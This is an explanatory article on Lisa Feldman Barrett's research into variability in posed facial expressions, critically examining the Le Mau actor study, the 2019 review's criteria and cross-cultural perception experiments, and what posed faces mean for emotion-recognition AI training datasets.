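# Lisa Feldman Barrett's research on variability in posed expressions and emotion-AI training data

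## Posed faces in emotion research and in training data

Lisa Feldman Barrett is a psychologist at Northeastern University who studies what emotions are and how people express and perceive them. She and her colleagues have tested whether each emotion has its own facial expression that other people can recognise.

Many people assume that particular facial expressions communicate particular emotions, and some software depends on this assumption. An emotion-recognition model assigns an emotion word, or a score for each of several words, to a picture of a face. In 2018 Microsoft offered one for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Its website described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) quotes this passage as an example of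 the belief it examines.

Developers train emotion-AI models on photographs, many of which show posed expressions, which people made on request or in performance, whether or not they felt the emotion. Spontaneous expressions occur during an event without anyone asking for them. Whether we can learn anything about feelings from a model trained on posed faces depends partly on an older dispute in psychology, in which Barrett is involved.

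According to Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain creates emotions by using concepts learned from experience and culture to interpret sensations from the body and surroundings. *Using the theory of constructed emotion* quotes her description of an emotion as "the brain's best guess". Because an event does not set off a ready-made circuit for anger or fear, two episodes of anger may have little in common physically, including in the face.

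### Two accounts of why faces vary

The older and more familiar account is the basic emotion view, which most people associate with the psychologist Paul Ekman. On this view certain emotions evolved their own prototypical facial configurations, such as a scowl for anger, a smile for happiness and a wide-eyed gasp for fear. (A facial configuration is a combination of facial movements, named without assuming what it expresses.)

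Proponents of the view do not believe that every angry person scowls, though critics sometimes describe it that way. In the original version, people depart from the prototype when something else intervenes, such as a cultural rule about who may show anger to whom, or an effort to keep a straight face. The revised version allows more variation in the expression itself. An angry person may add a widened mouth to the scowl, or leave the eyebrows still. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) states what the view does require, which is that people scowl in anger often enough, and seldom enough otherwise, for an observer to infer anger from a scowl with high confidence.

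Le Mau and colleagues, including Barrett, named the rival claim the context-sensitivity hypothesis, which is that people express the same emotion with different faces in different situations, and different emotions with similar faces. Someone angry might scowl, widen their eyes or laugh, depending on who is present and what they want to achieve, and someone who scowls may only be concentrating. Barrett's favourite illustration, which she uses again in *Context Reconsidered*, is a close-up of Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Her face takes on a different emotional meaning once viewers learn who she is and what has just happened.

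Basic emotion theorists and Barrett both expect angry faces to vary, so finding dissimilar ones does not settle the dispute. They disagree about how much the faces vary and why. Basic emotion theorists think the situation modifies an underlying expression, while Barrett thinks there is no underlying expression and the situation helps to make the face what it is. When other researchers tried to assign the bodily side of emotion to one theory and the feelings to the other, Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* that the two theories are "intrinsically irreconcilable".

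### Describing a face without naming an emotion

To test either account, researchers need to record facial movements without assuming what emotion they express. Most use the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides facial activity into numbered action units (AUs), each a visible movement that corresponds to one muscle or a small group of muscles.

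A coder records a smile as 6 + 12 if the person raises the cheeks, wrinkling the skin at the outer corners of the eyes (AU6), and pulls up the corners of the lips (AU12). A scowl of the kind that Ekman and colleagues proposed for anger is 4 + 5 + 7 + 23 (lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened lids and tightened lips). These codes describe only facial movements, and researchers add labels such as "happiness" and "anger" according to their theory of emotion. Theorists do not fully agree on which movements belong to each emotion. A 2019 version for anger by Dacher Keltner and colleagues drops AU7 and adds a raised chin and pressed lips (AU17 and AU24).

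FACS coding is slow because coders train for many weeks and then work through video frame by frame. Algorithms can do part of the work, and their coding matches that of experts more than 90% of the time on well-lit, frontal, deliberately posed faces. They do worse on everyday pictures. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2017 competition in which 38 algorithms, after training on a million images, scored below 83% on accuracy and below 0.65 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed movements and false alarms. The task was only to detect facial movements, not to infer what the person felt.

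### The usual posing experiment

Researchers can ask people to show an emotion, then use a coding system to compare the resulting face with the predicted configuration. Usually, untrained volunteers hear one short scenario for each emotion, such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it", and make the face they believe goes with it. Daniel Cordaro and colleagues (2018) did this with students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States, for 22 emotions. Hillary Elfenbein and colleagues (2007) gave students in Canada and Gabon dictionary definitions of ten emotions, let them practise in front of a mirror, and asked them to make faces their friends would easily understand.

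In both experiments, the poses for anger, fear and surprise matched the predictions fairly well. Poses for happiness matched less well, and poses for disgust and sadness matched poorly.

Ekman had tried something similar among the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who then had little contact with the West. He read people brief stories, asked them to show how the person in the story would look, and filmed them. Thirty-four American students then watched the films of nine participants and chose one of six emotion words for each pose. They picked the intended word for 73% of the happy poses, 68% of the sad, 51% of the angry, 46% of the disgusted, 27% of the surprised and 18% of the fearful. A recent review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, describes this as recognition "with high accuracy", which seems generous, since guessing among six words would give about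 17% and the students therefore did no better than chance on fear.

Critics object to the design more than to the numbers. The prompt names an emotion but describes almost no situation, so volunteers rely mostly on a general idea of what anger, for example, looks like. Each emotion usually has one scenario, so a person who would show anger in several ways can show only one. Asking volunteers to make a face their friends would understand also encourages conventional expressions. In Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI*, Barrett argues that prompts with so little detail cue people to fall back on stereotypes.

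Students in five countries still agreed with one another to a considerable extent, and a defender of the method can rightly say that this needs explaining. But they agreed on what an angry face is supposed to look like, which people can learn from films, children's books and emojis. Studies of people blind from birth also suggest that knowing the standard pose depends, at least in part, on having seen it. When blind and sighted participants heard descriptions of emotional situations and posed a response, the sighted participants came closer to the predicted configurations for negative emotions.

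In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* (2019), Sato, Hyniewska and colleagues had 65 participants pose six emotions from scenarios and also imitate photographs of the prototypes. The imitation task is a useful control because it lets researchers separate what people can do with their faces from what they choose to do. The 2021 study by Le Mau and colleagues instead used photographs of professional actors posing from detailed scenes.

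Posed faces also became the standard material for experiments on how people perceive emotion. The review's *Supplemental Material* (2019) traces how this happened. In the 1960s Ekman's group took a large set of photographs, collected by the psychologist Silvan Tomkins, in which actors posed nine emotions. The group showed participants the photographs with a short list of emotion words, and kept the photographs that participants labelled as expected. It dropped contempt, interest and shame because people did not label them reliably, which is how the field arrived at six emotions. This kind of selection produces clear stimuli, but it removes ambiguous faces before researchers can study the ambiguity.

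Psychologists have since relied on ready-made sets of posed photographs, including Ekman and Friesen's Pictures of Facial Affect, the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces (KDEF) and NimStim.

### How a model learns from labelled faces

Computer scientists needed the same kind of material in larger amounts. They have drawn on three sources, which *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) describes in its survey of the field.

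Some early datasets were made in laboratories. For JAFFE, released in 1998, ten Japanese women posed six expressions. The Cohn-Kanade dataset also shows people posing expressions under controlled conditions. The pictures are clean, but the datasets are small and the people in them are not very diverse.

Film offered more variety. Acted Facial Expressions in the Wild (AFEW) uses clips from 54 films, and a later dataset, DFEW, has 16,372 clips. AFEW's creators argued that skilled actors were an acceptable substitute for people with real emotions because there was so little real-life footage. Khan and Stinson are unconvinced because actors play to a camera and exaggerate so the audience will understand.

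The largest image collections come from the web. Researchers type emotion words into a search engine, download the faces it returns, and have people label them. FER2013, AffectNet and RAF-DB all began this way. FER2013 was made for a machine-learning competition in 2013. AffectNet has about a million images, of which annotators labelled 291,651 by hand in eight categories (seven emotions and "neutral"). RAF-DB has 29,672 images in seven categories. Computer scientists call such pictures "in the wild", but Khan and Stinson judged about two in five of those they sampled from AffectNet and RAF-DB to be posed.

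Training is much the same whatever the source. The developer has *n* pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is an image and *y*ᵢ its label, the emotion word attached to it. For each image the model computes a probability for every possible label. The developer then adjusts the model's internal parameters, step by step, to reduce the average error, commonly

L = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ).

An image adds about 0.1 to the sum (using natural logarithms) if the model gives the attached label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. Over many rounds, the model comes to rely on whatever visual patterns best predict the labels, which may be lowered brows but may also be lighting or the angle of the head.

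The developer tests the model on images kept out of training. The model's accuracy is the share of these images for which its top choice matches the label. Khan and Stinson picked two models from a public leaderboard, one with 88.98% accuracy on RAF-DB and one with 66.29% on AffectNet.

Such a figure is the share of held-out images on which the model's answer matches the dataset's label. Those images come from the same collection as the training images and were labeled by the same procedure. If annotators call every scowl "anger", a model that does the same will score well, whatever the people in the photographs felt. In some datasets, the labels depend on theory more directly. Annotators record action units and then convert them into emotions by rule, so that AU6 with AU12 becomes "happy". A model trained on those labels learns the basic emotion view's rules, and its test score measures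 how well it has learned them.

### The 2019 review and its thresholds

The Association for Psychological Science asked Barrett and four other scientists whether the recipes hold for people in general. The other four were Ralph Adolphs, a neuroscientist at Caltech; Stacy Marsella, a computer scientist at Northeastern who works with virtual humans; Aleix Martinez, a computer-vision researcher at Ohio State; and Seth Pollak, who studies child development at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The editors chose people who disagreed with one another, according to Scientific American, and the group read around 1,000 papers over two and a half years. Barrett had a theory at stake, which is a reason for some caution. However, the group included earlier experiments by Adolphs and by Pollak among those it faulted for treating posed stereotypes as the expressions of emotion.

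They set four criteria for inferring an emotion from a face. Reliability is how consistently the predicted facial configuration occurs with an emotion, and specificity is how far it occurs only with that emotion. The other two are generalisability across studies and populations, and validity, which requires independent evidence that the person is really in the emotional state.

For reliability and specificity the authors took over thresholds that researchers sympathetic to the basic emotion view had suggested for perception experiments:

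| Rate | Support |
|---|---|
| 70% and above | strong |
| 40–69% | moderate |
| 20–39% | weak |

They counted anything under 20% as no support. By this scale, the American students' judgements of the Fore poses gave strong support for happiness, moderate support for sadness, anger and disgust, weak support for surprise, and none for fear.

The cut-offs are conventions, and a high reliability figure can mislead on its own. Reliability is the probability of a scowl given anger, *p*(scowl | anger). A person or a program looking at a face needs the reverse, *p*(anger | scowl), and that depends also on how often people scowl for other reasons and how common anger is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people scowl in 70% of angry moments and 10% of all other moments, and that they are angry 5% of the time. Then

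*p*(anger | scowl) = (0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27.

Reliability here is strong, and yet nearly three scowls in four have nothing to do with anger.

The reviewers' findings were much weaker than that. Adults do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but the reliability was weak for spontaneous expressions, both in the laboratory and outside it, and ranged from weak to strong for posed ones. The reviewers could say little about specificity in adults for either kind of expression, because most studies had not reported how often the predicted face appeared without the predicted emotion. This gap in the evidence does not prove that scowls are uninformative, but the reviewers considered it reason enough to reject the way companies were inferring feelings from faces. "They can detect a scowl, but that's not the same thing as detecting anger," Barrett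 told The Verge, in an interview excerpted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*.

In an article published alongside the review, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* page summarises, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner agreed that six emotions and six faces are too few. They argued that people express more than 20 emotions, through the voice and body as well as the face, and that these expressions vary between cultures and situations. Cowen's group called for larger datasets and more machine learning to map the expressions properly, while Barrett's group saw reason to stop reading emotions from faces for now.

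## The 2021 study of professional actors' photographs

Le Mau and colleagues wanted poses based on detailed situations and found them in two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, *In Character: Actors Acting* (2006) and *Caught in the Act: Actors Acting* (2013). Schatz gave each actor a character and a scene, sometimes with directions or dialogue, and took photographs as the actor developed the part. In one scene, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. In another, a woman rejected by her lover confronts him and his wife as they leave a restaurant.

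The books contain 731 scenes with photographs. The researchers left out 127 because hands covered the face or the head tilted too far for coding. The remaining 604 show 155 actors, so the average actor appears about four times.

Barrett told Northeastern University that the scenes contained no emotion words such as "sad", which might have prompted an actor to frown. According to the published article, a few scenes did contain words such as "angry" or "surprised", although the actors were told to play the whole scene rather than one emotion. The discrepancy barely weakens the study, since such words should have made stereotyped poses more likely.

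### Sorting the scenes and coding the faces

Schatz had not sorted his scenes by emotion, so the researchers had to decide which ones to count as anger, fear and so on. They recruited 839 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read about 30 scenes without seeing the photographs and, for each of 13 emotions, answered whether the character was experiencing it and, if so, how strongly, from 1 (slightly) to 4 (intensely). Forty people rated each scene.

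The researchers assigned each scene to the emotion with the highest median rating. If two emotions tied, they chose the one whose ratings varied less. If the tie remained, they chose the emotion whose predicted face best matched the actor's pose. This last step is somewhat circular, because the researchers used the face to choose the category they then tested it against. It also favours the basic emotion view.

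An "anger scene" in this study is therefore one in which anger was the strongest emotion, though often not the only one. On average, a scene had a median rating of at least 1 on nearly four of the 13 emotions (29%). A defender of the basic emotion view could object that we shouldn't expect a textbook scowl from an actor playing anger mixed with fear and embarrassment. Le Mau and colleagues reply that real emotional episodes are complicated too, and that the usual one-line prompts are artificial.

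Three certified coders recorded which of the action units from AU1 to AU27 each face showed, and how strongly. They worked by hand because they had found that software systematically miscoded certain movements in these pictures.

### The match score

To compare two faces, the researchers used a measure from Cordaro, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Universals and cultural variations in 22 emotional expressions across five cultures*. The match score is twice the number of action units the faces share, divided by the total number of action units in both:

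*m* = 2 × (shared units) / (units in face A + units in face B).

Suppose, to invent an example, that the actor playing the biker shouts. He lowers his brows, tightens his eyelids, raises his upper lip, parts his lips and stretches his mouth open (4 + 7 + 10 + 25 + 27). The scowl that Ekman and colleagues predicted for anger has four units (4 + 5 + 7 + 23). The faces share AU4 and AU7, so

*m* = (2 × 2) / (4 + 5) = 4/9 ≈ 0.44.

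The researchers would count this as a moderate match because they converted the 2019 review's thresholds of 40% and 70% into match scores of 0.4 and 0.7.

The result depends on which list of movements is used. The biker's shout scores only 0.20 against the list for anger by Keltner and colleagues (4 + 5 + 17 + 23 + 24), but 0.50 against the longer list (4 + 5 + 7 + 23 + 25 + 26 + 29) in *Images of Compound Affect (IsCA)* (2021), a collection of reference photographs. Le Mau and colleagues therefore scored each pose against every variant they had collected for the emotion and took the median. They regarded this as a compromise, since the highest score would have favoured the basic emotion view and the lowest the context-sensitivity hypothesis.

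Additional movements also lower the score. An actor who made all four movements of Ekman's scowl and four others would score 8/12, or 0.67, just below the strong range, even though the revised basic emotion view allows people to add movements to the prototype. There is also no obvious reason why a threshold for perception experiments, such as 40% of observers choosing the expected word, should apply to the overlap between two lists of movements.

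### How closely the actors matched the predictions

Poses for nine of the 13 emotions had a median match score below 0.4. The table also gives the agreement between coders, which the researchers measured with the same score on 211 of the photographs.

| Emotion | Scenes | Median match with predicted face | Median coder agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 128 | below 0.4 | 0.71 |
| Fear | 94 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
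| Surprise | 78 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Happiness | 64 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Interest | 63 | below 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Sadness | 50 | below 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Embarrassment | 38 | below 0.4 (partly simulated) | 0.73 |
| Amusement | 24 | below 0.4 (partly simulated) | 0.67 |
| Disgust | 24 | below 0.4 | 0.71 |
| Pride | 19 | below 0.4 (simulated) | 0.67 |
| Contempt | 11 | below 0.4 | 0.84 |
| Shame | 9 | below 0.4 (simulated) | 0.75 |
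| Awe | 2 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Awe has the highest score, 0.63, but this is best ignored. The category has only two scenes, and the mean and standard deviation of their ratings (2.00 and 2.83) imply that one had a median awe rating of 4 and the other 0. A scene with a rating of 0 can join a category only if every other emotion also has a median of 0, so the tie-breaking rules must have put it there, quite possibly the rule that used the face.

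The results for pride and shame have a different problem, which is that they were simulated. The predicted faces for both emotions consist of head and eye movements, which the researchers could not verify from the photographs. In each of 1,000 runs, they marked a missing movement as present with a probability of 0.104, the median frequency of the movements they had been able to code, then took the median score. For shame, which requires a lowered head and lowered eyes, both movements would be absent in about 80% of runs (0.896² ≈ 0.80), so the median would be zero whatever the actor had done. The low scores for pride and shame are therefore no evidence about how actors pose those emotions. The predicted faces for embarrassment and amusement also include a head movement, so their scores are partly simulated.

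That leaves seven emotions with usable scores and more than a handful of scenes, plus contempt with 11. Of the seven, happiness, fear and surprise reached the moderate range, and anger, sadness, disgust and interest did not. Coding errors probably lowered some of these scores. Two experts coding the same fearful face typically overlapped by only 0.57, so the 0.44 for fear may be closer to the attainable maximum than it looks on a scale that runs to 1. Le Mau and colleagues acknowledge that coder agreement was lower than ideal, though in line with other studies where posers weren't told which muscles to move.

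The general result held up in several checks. The researchers reran the analysis with many combinations of defensible choices, a method called multiverse analysis, and the average reliability across the 13 emotions was 0.37, compared with 0.32 in the main analysis. They also repeated the analysis with only the 444 scenes rated 3 or higher for intensity. The average was 0.30, practically unchanged, although some basic emotion theorists expect intense events to produce the clearest prototypes. This is a difficulty for the basic emotion view wherever one draws the line between weak and moderate reliability.

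### Did the actors scowl 30% of the time?

In their discussion, Le Mau and colleagues write that the actors "scowled about 30% of the time when posing anger", and compare this with a similar figure from meta-analyses of how often angry people scowl. The 30% appears to be the median match score for anger, read as a percentage. But a match score measures how much of a scowl a face contains, not how many faces are scowls.

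Very different sets of poses can produce a median of about 0.3. If every actor made three movements and shared just one with the four-unit scowl, every pose would score 2/7, or 0.29, and none would count as a scowl. If 45 actors in 100 produced a perfect scowl and the other 55 scored 0.29, the median would still be 0.29. A median below 0.4 shows that fewer than half of the anger poses reached the researchers' threshold for a match, but not what percentage did.

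Barrett conflated the two quantities again in *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an opinion article in Scientific American. She wrote that people in urban cultures scowl in anger, "or make some of the facial movements for a scowl", about 35% of the time. Any such figure depends heavily on whether partial scowls count.

An older study, Carroll and Russell's *Facial Expressions in Hollywood Portrayal of Emotion* (1997), counted how often actors in four films known for realistic acting showed the face predicted for each emotion. Actors whom judges considered happy smiled in 97% of cases. For surprise, fear, anger, disgust and sadness, the complete predicted face appeared in 0 to 31% of cases, and the actors typically used only one or two parts of it.

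The match score of 0.50 that Le Mau and colleagues found for happiness is compatible with nearly all of the actors portraying happiness smiling. A person who raises the cheeks and pulls up the lip corners while making four other movements scores 4/8 against the two-unit smile. For the other emotions, however, the film study found a similar pattern to theirs without relying on an overlap score.

The film study also suggests another explanation, because Carroll and Russell thought their results favoured theories in which an expression is made of separable parts. *Are facial expressions of emotion produced by categorical affect programs* (Scherer and Ellgring, 2007) reached a similar view. It had 12 professional actors portray 14 emotions and found little evidence of prototypes. Le Mau and colleagues overlooked this experiment when they wrote that they knew of no earlier research on the topic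 that had used professional actors' poses. In Scherer's theory, individual movements follow from how a person appraises an event, for instance as new or as an obstacle. The face would then vary with the situation, as Barrett expects, but a lowered brow might still have a fairly stable meaning. A score for the whole face cannot show whether individual movements have such stable meanings.

### How specific the faces were

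The researchers next asked how often a scowl, or another predicted face, turned up in scenes of the wrong emotion. They took all the poses that matched a predicted face with a score of at least 0.4 and calculated

*p* = *k* / *n*,

where *n* is the number of matching poses and *k* is the number of those that came from scenes strongly evoking some other emotion. Specificity is 1 − *p*. They could calculate it for nine emotions, and the average *p* was 0.58. Anger did best, with a specificity of 0.52.

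Le Mau and colleagues call *p* a false positive rate, which in statistics would ordinarily mean the share of non-anger scenes in which an actor scowled. Their formula divides by the number of scowls, so *p* is a false discovery rate. This rate is more useful to someone looking at a face, but it depends heavily on how many anger scenes the books contain.

This matters for their statistical tests, which found that all nine rates were higher than chance, set at 0.11, or one in nine. With nine equally common emotions, a random guess would be right one time in nine, but *p* is how often the guess is wrong. The tests therefore show only that more than 11% of the matches were errors, which would be true even of quite an informative signal.

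The share of anger scenes is a better benchmark. Of the 604 scenes, 128 (21%) were anger scenes. If scowls were unrelated to anger, about 79% of them would occur in other scenes, but the reported rate was 48%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that 52% of scowls occurred in anger scenes, compared with the 21% expected by chance.

That comparison is approximate and probably overstates how well a scowl indicates anger. A scowl counted as a false positive only if the scene's median rating was below 2 for anger and above 2 for another emotion. Scowls in mild scenes, and in scenes that mixed anger with something else, stayed in the denominator without counting as errors. Under the same rule, random scowls would produce a rate below 79%. There were 444 high-intensity scenes, of which at most 128 were anger scenes, so the expected rate could be as low as 316/604, about 52%, or lower if many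 scenes were mixed. At some point in that range, a scowl becomes only slightly better than chance as a sign of anger. The reported totals don't establish how much a scowl revealed about the scene, though even on the favourable reading an observer would be wrong about half the time.

The same counting rule affects what looks like the study's most surprising result. When the researchers kept only the 444 high-intensity scenes, the average false positive rate rose from 0.58 to 0.77. Removing the mild scenes would by itself produce most of this increase, because they could hardly ever supply a false positive and mainly added to the denominator. If matching faces were equally common in mild and intense scenes, the rate would rise to 0.58 × 604/444, or about 0.79, without any difference in how the actors posed. The researchers suggest that intense scenes evoke more emotions at once, which their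 ratings confirm, or that strong feelings produce faces people associate with a different emotion, as when someone cries for joy. Both may also be true.

Similarities between the predicted faces also account for some of the low specificity. *Images of Compound Affect (IsCA)* lists eight action units for fear and four for surprise, and three of these are shared. A perfect surprise face would therefore score 6/12, or 0.50, as a match for fear, and could count as a false positive for fear in a surprise scene. The multiverse analysis, which varied such choices, gave an average specificity of 0.36, lower than the 0.42 in the main analysis. Modest specificity is therefore robust to the researchers' choices, even if the comparison with chance is not.

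### Looking for other groups

The researchers' earlier analyses started from 13 English emotion words, but they also tried to discover groups without them. Each scene had a profile of 13 median ratings, and an algorithm grouped scenes with similar profiles. It could produce anything from one group of all 604 scenes to 604 groups of one. For each possible number of groups, the researchers compared the actors' poses within each group, pair by pair, and calculated the median match score. They kept the solution with the highest score, 0.4. It had 80 groups, 34 of which scored 0.4 or more.

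The algorithm found 34 groups. It might have found about 13, each with its predicted face, if the 13 emotions had prototypical faces. Only one group, containing 11 scenes, resembled a single predicted emotion. Its poses looked moderately like the face for fear, with raised brows and parted lips. Another group, with 18 scenes, resembled a mixture of fear and surprise. Le Mau and colleagues report that the rest did not resemble the faces researchers usually study.

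That description fits one of their own examples poorly. The poses in group 68 shared raised cheeks, tightened lids and pulled-up lip corners (action units 6 + 7 + 12). This is a smile, and it scores 0.80 against the two-unit face for happiness. The group departed from the basic emotion view in its scenes, which raters had most associated with different emotions (happiness, interest, pride and surprise). A person might well smile in all four kinds of scene. Across the 34 groups, the common face matched between four and five of the predicted faces on average, so most groups resembled too many emotions to count as evidence for any one.

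Many of the groups had higher match scores than the 13 emotion categories, which the researchers take as support for the context-sensitivity hypothesis. They suggest that actors facing very similar situations made similar faces, and that one English word is too coarse to capture the similarity. The idea is plausible, but the comparison is weak because the group scores measure how closely actors' poses matched one another, while the emotion category scores measure how closely each pose matched a theorist's prototype. The anger poses might resemble one another more than they resemble Ekman's scowl, but testing this would require a pose-to-pose score for anger.

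Small groups make the problem worse. Ten of the 12 most reliable groups contained only two to four poses, and a two-pose group's score depends on a single pair. When researchers choose the best of 604 possible solutions, some pairs will match well by luck. Shuffling the photographs among the scenes and repeating the procedure would show how many do. Even if the groups are real, Cowen and his colleagues could cite them as support for their own longer list of emotions.

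### How far the actors' poses generalise

Le Mau and colleagues chose actors because their careers depend on portraying emotion convincingly. Evidence that acting gives people special expertise is mixed. *The impact of acting training on emotion recognition and expression*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which actors' poses looked more intense than non-actors' for six emotions, and actors showed stronger muscle activity for joy and anger. More intense poses are not necessarily more realistic, and a photographer assembling a book may also prefer striking faces to typical ones.

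The study also replaced untrained volunteers with professional actors and one-line prompts with detailed scenes. Because the same actors did not also pose from the one-line prompts, it is unclear how much of the variety came from the scenes and how much from the actors' training.

The photographs are stills, so they omit the timing and order of movements, which may help distinguish one expression from another. The actors worked in an English-speaking, North American setting, and all the raters lived in the United States. Le Mau and colleagues expect that a wider range of cultures would have lowered reliability and specificity further. They also concede that the results may overstate the support for fear, happiness and surprise, because stereotypes could come to mind more readily when someone poses for a still photograph.

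Nobody measured what the actors felt, either. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that posed expressions cannot show how the face reflects an internal emotion, because there is no such emotion to compare with the face. They mainly discuss the standard sets of posed photographs, and some actors may work themselves into the feeling, but without a record of it the objection applies to Schatz's pictures too. The 2021 study is evidence about how skilled people portray emotional situations. It still bears on the older posing experiments, because their volunteers were not known to be angry or afraid either, and many psychologists have taken those volunteers' more uniform faces as support for the basic emotion view.

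## What observers see in posed faces, and what a label records

Annotators who label training images rarely know what the person pictured felt, so most labels record an observer's judgement. Barrett and her colleagues have run several experiments on how people make such judgements, including one with the actors' photographs.

### Rating the actors' faces with and without the scenes

For the second half of their study, Le Mau and colleagues recruited new raters through Mechanical Turk. Of these, 842 each rated about 30 of the faces alone, and 845 each rated about 30 faces together with the scenes the actors were playing. Both groups used the same 13 emotions and scale as the people who had read the scenes without the faces. Each photograph therefore had three sets of 13 median ratings: one for the face, one for the scene and one for the two together.

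The researchers then calculated how closely these sets of ratings agreed. A correlation (*r*) of 1 means that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means that they had no linear relationship. Ratings of the face and scene together had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scene alone, and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. The correlation between ratings of the face alone and ratings of the scene alone was much lower, at 0.37.

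People therefore relied more on the scene, but they did not ignore the face. Suppose a photograph had exactly these three correlations. The scene and the face together would account for about 85% of the variation in the pair's ratings. Of this, 41 points would come from the scene only, 14 from the face only, and the rest from information they shared. (The three medians may come from different photographs, so this is only a rough guide.)

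When the researchers analysed each emotion separately, the scene predicted ratings of the face and scene together better than the face did for every emotion except anger, 12 in all. A scowl may be more informative than other faces, which would fit anger's relatively high specificity in the actors' poses. Or Americans may have an especially firm idea of what an angry face looks like. Either would lead raters to trust the face, so we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

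The materials probably favoured the scenes over the faces. The average face evoked only one or two of the 13 emotions (11%), compared with nearly four for the average scene. Face ratings that are mostly zeros can't predict a complicated mixture of emotions very well. The researchers also cropped the photographs to the head and neck, which removed the actors' posture, but left the scenes intact.

Le Mau and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which context dominated even when it was more ambiguous than the face. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that context matters, but the gap between 0.84 and 0.66 might have been smaller with vaguer scenes or uncropped photographs.

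The correlation of 0.37 may be the most important result for training data. An annotator who sees only a cropped face is in much the same position as the people who rated the faces alone, whose ratings only loosely indicated the situation the actor was portraying.

### How Himba and American participants sorted faces

All of these raters lived in the United States, as did many of the people who developed the standard posed photographs. For *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (2014), Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, including Barrett, tested 54 Himba, who herd goats and cattle in remote north-western Namibia, and 67 visitors to the Boston Museum of Science.

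Participants received 36 photographs of six African American people, each posing anger, disgust, fear, sadness, happiness and a neutral face. The researchers asked them to sort the photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile was feeling the same emotion. Half could make as many piles as they liked, without further help. The other half first heard the words for the five emotions and "neutral" in their own language, and were reminded of them as they sorted.

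Without the words, the Americans put smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces into largely separate groups, but mixed the sad faces with the disgusted ones. The Himba separated the smiling, wide-eyed and neutral faces fairly well and mixed the rest. When describing their piles, the Americans used an average of 4.45 emotion words of the expected kind per person, and the Himba used 0.81. The Himba more often named actions, such as laughing or looking at something (2.38 per person, against 0.84 for the Americans).

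Hearing the words helped the Americans separate all six poses. Among the Himba, only the smiling and wide-eyed faces formed clear groups, and the neutral group became more mixed. Gendron and colleagues also calculated a consistency score, the percentage of faces sorted into piles where their posed emotion was in the majority. The Himba scored 49.6% and the Americans 67.1%. Across both cultures, the score was 58.6% with the words and 54.2% without them, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.067).

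The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence for a difference in how the two groups sorted the faces than for the claim that emotion words caused people to see the expected categories. The researchers do report other signs that words mattered, such as that the Himba grouped some poses more tightly. They also acknowledge that the Himba may not often use the translated words.

The commentary *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* points out that each kind of test favors a different conclusion. Experimenters who supply emotion words may teach participants the categories they are trying to find. But if people sort faces freely and don't produce six piles, faces could still have some universal statistical connection with emotions. The Himba experiment is somewhat less open to this second objection because the researchers told everyone to sort by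 feeling, but a person can still notice a difference between two faces without using it to sort them.

### What Hadza participants called the faces

Barrett's group later worked with the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who hunt and gather much of their food. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020), 43 Hadza and 45 Americans looked at six posed faces and said in their own words what each person was feeling. The Americans gave the expected emotion 73% of the time, and the Hadza 24%.

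Responses varied widely between faces, which the average does not show. About 67% of the Hadza called the scowl angry, as did 69% of the Americans. But the Hadza also used the word for anger for 26% of the pouts, 21% of the wide-eyed gasps and 17% of the wrinkled noses. Less than half of their "anger" answers were about the scowl, compared with nearly all of the Americans'. The Hadza label was therefore fairly reliable but not very specific.

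Vocabulary may explain part of this. Gendron and colleagues found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a dictionary of the Hadza language, so one word may have to cover several unpleasant feelings. Many participants also named an action. Only 12% called the pouting person sad, but 42% said the person was crying. For the smile, 58% said the person was smiling or laughing. A defender of universal recognition could count some of these answers as correct. The researchers object that someone who says "crying" has not necessarily inferred sadness. That is true, but the answer doesn't show that they failed to infer it either.

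A second experiment avoided the vocabulary problem. Participants heard a short story that named an emotion and chose which of two faces matched it. In some trials, the faces differed in valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the person seemed to feel), such as a smile and a scowl. In others, they were similar in both valence and arousal (how activated the person seemed), such as a scowl and a fearful gasp. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

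The Hadza chose the expected face about 80% of the time when the faces differed in both valence and arousal, and 64% when they differed in neither. The Americans scored 90% and 87%. This suggests that some earlier experiments measured people's ability to tell pleasant from unpleasant faces more than their ability to recognise particular emotions.

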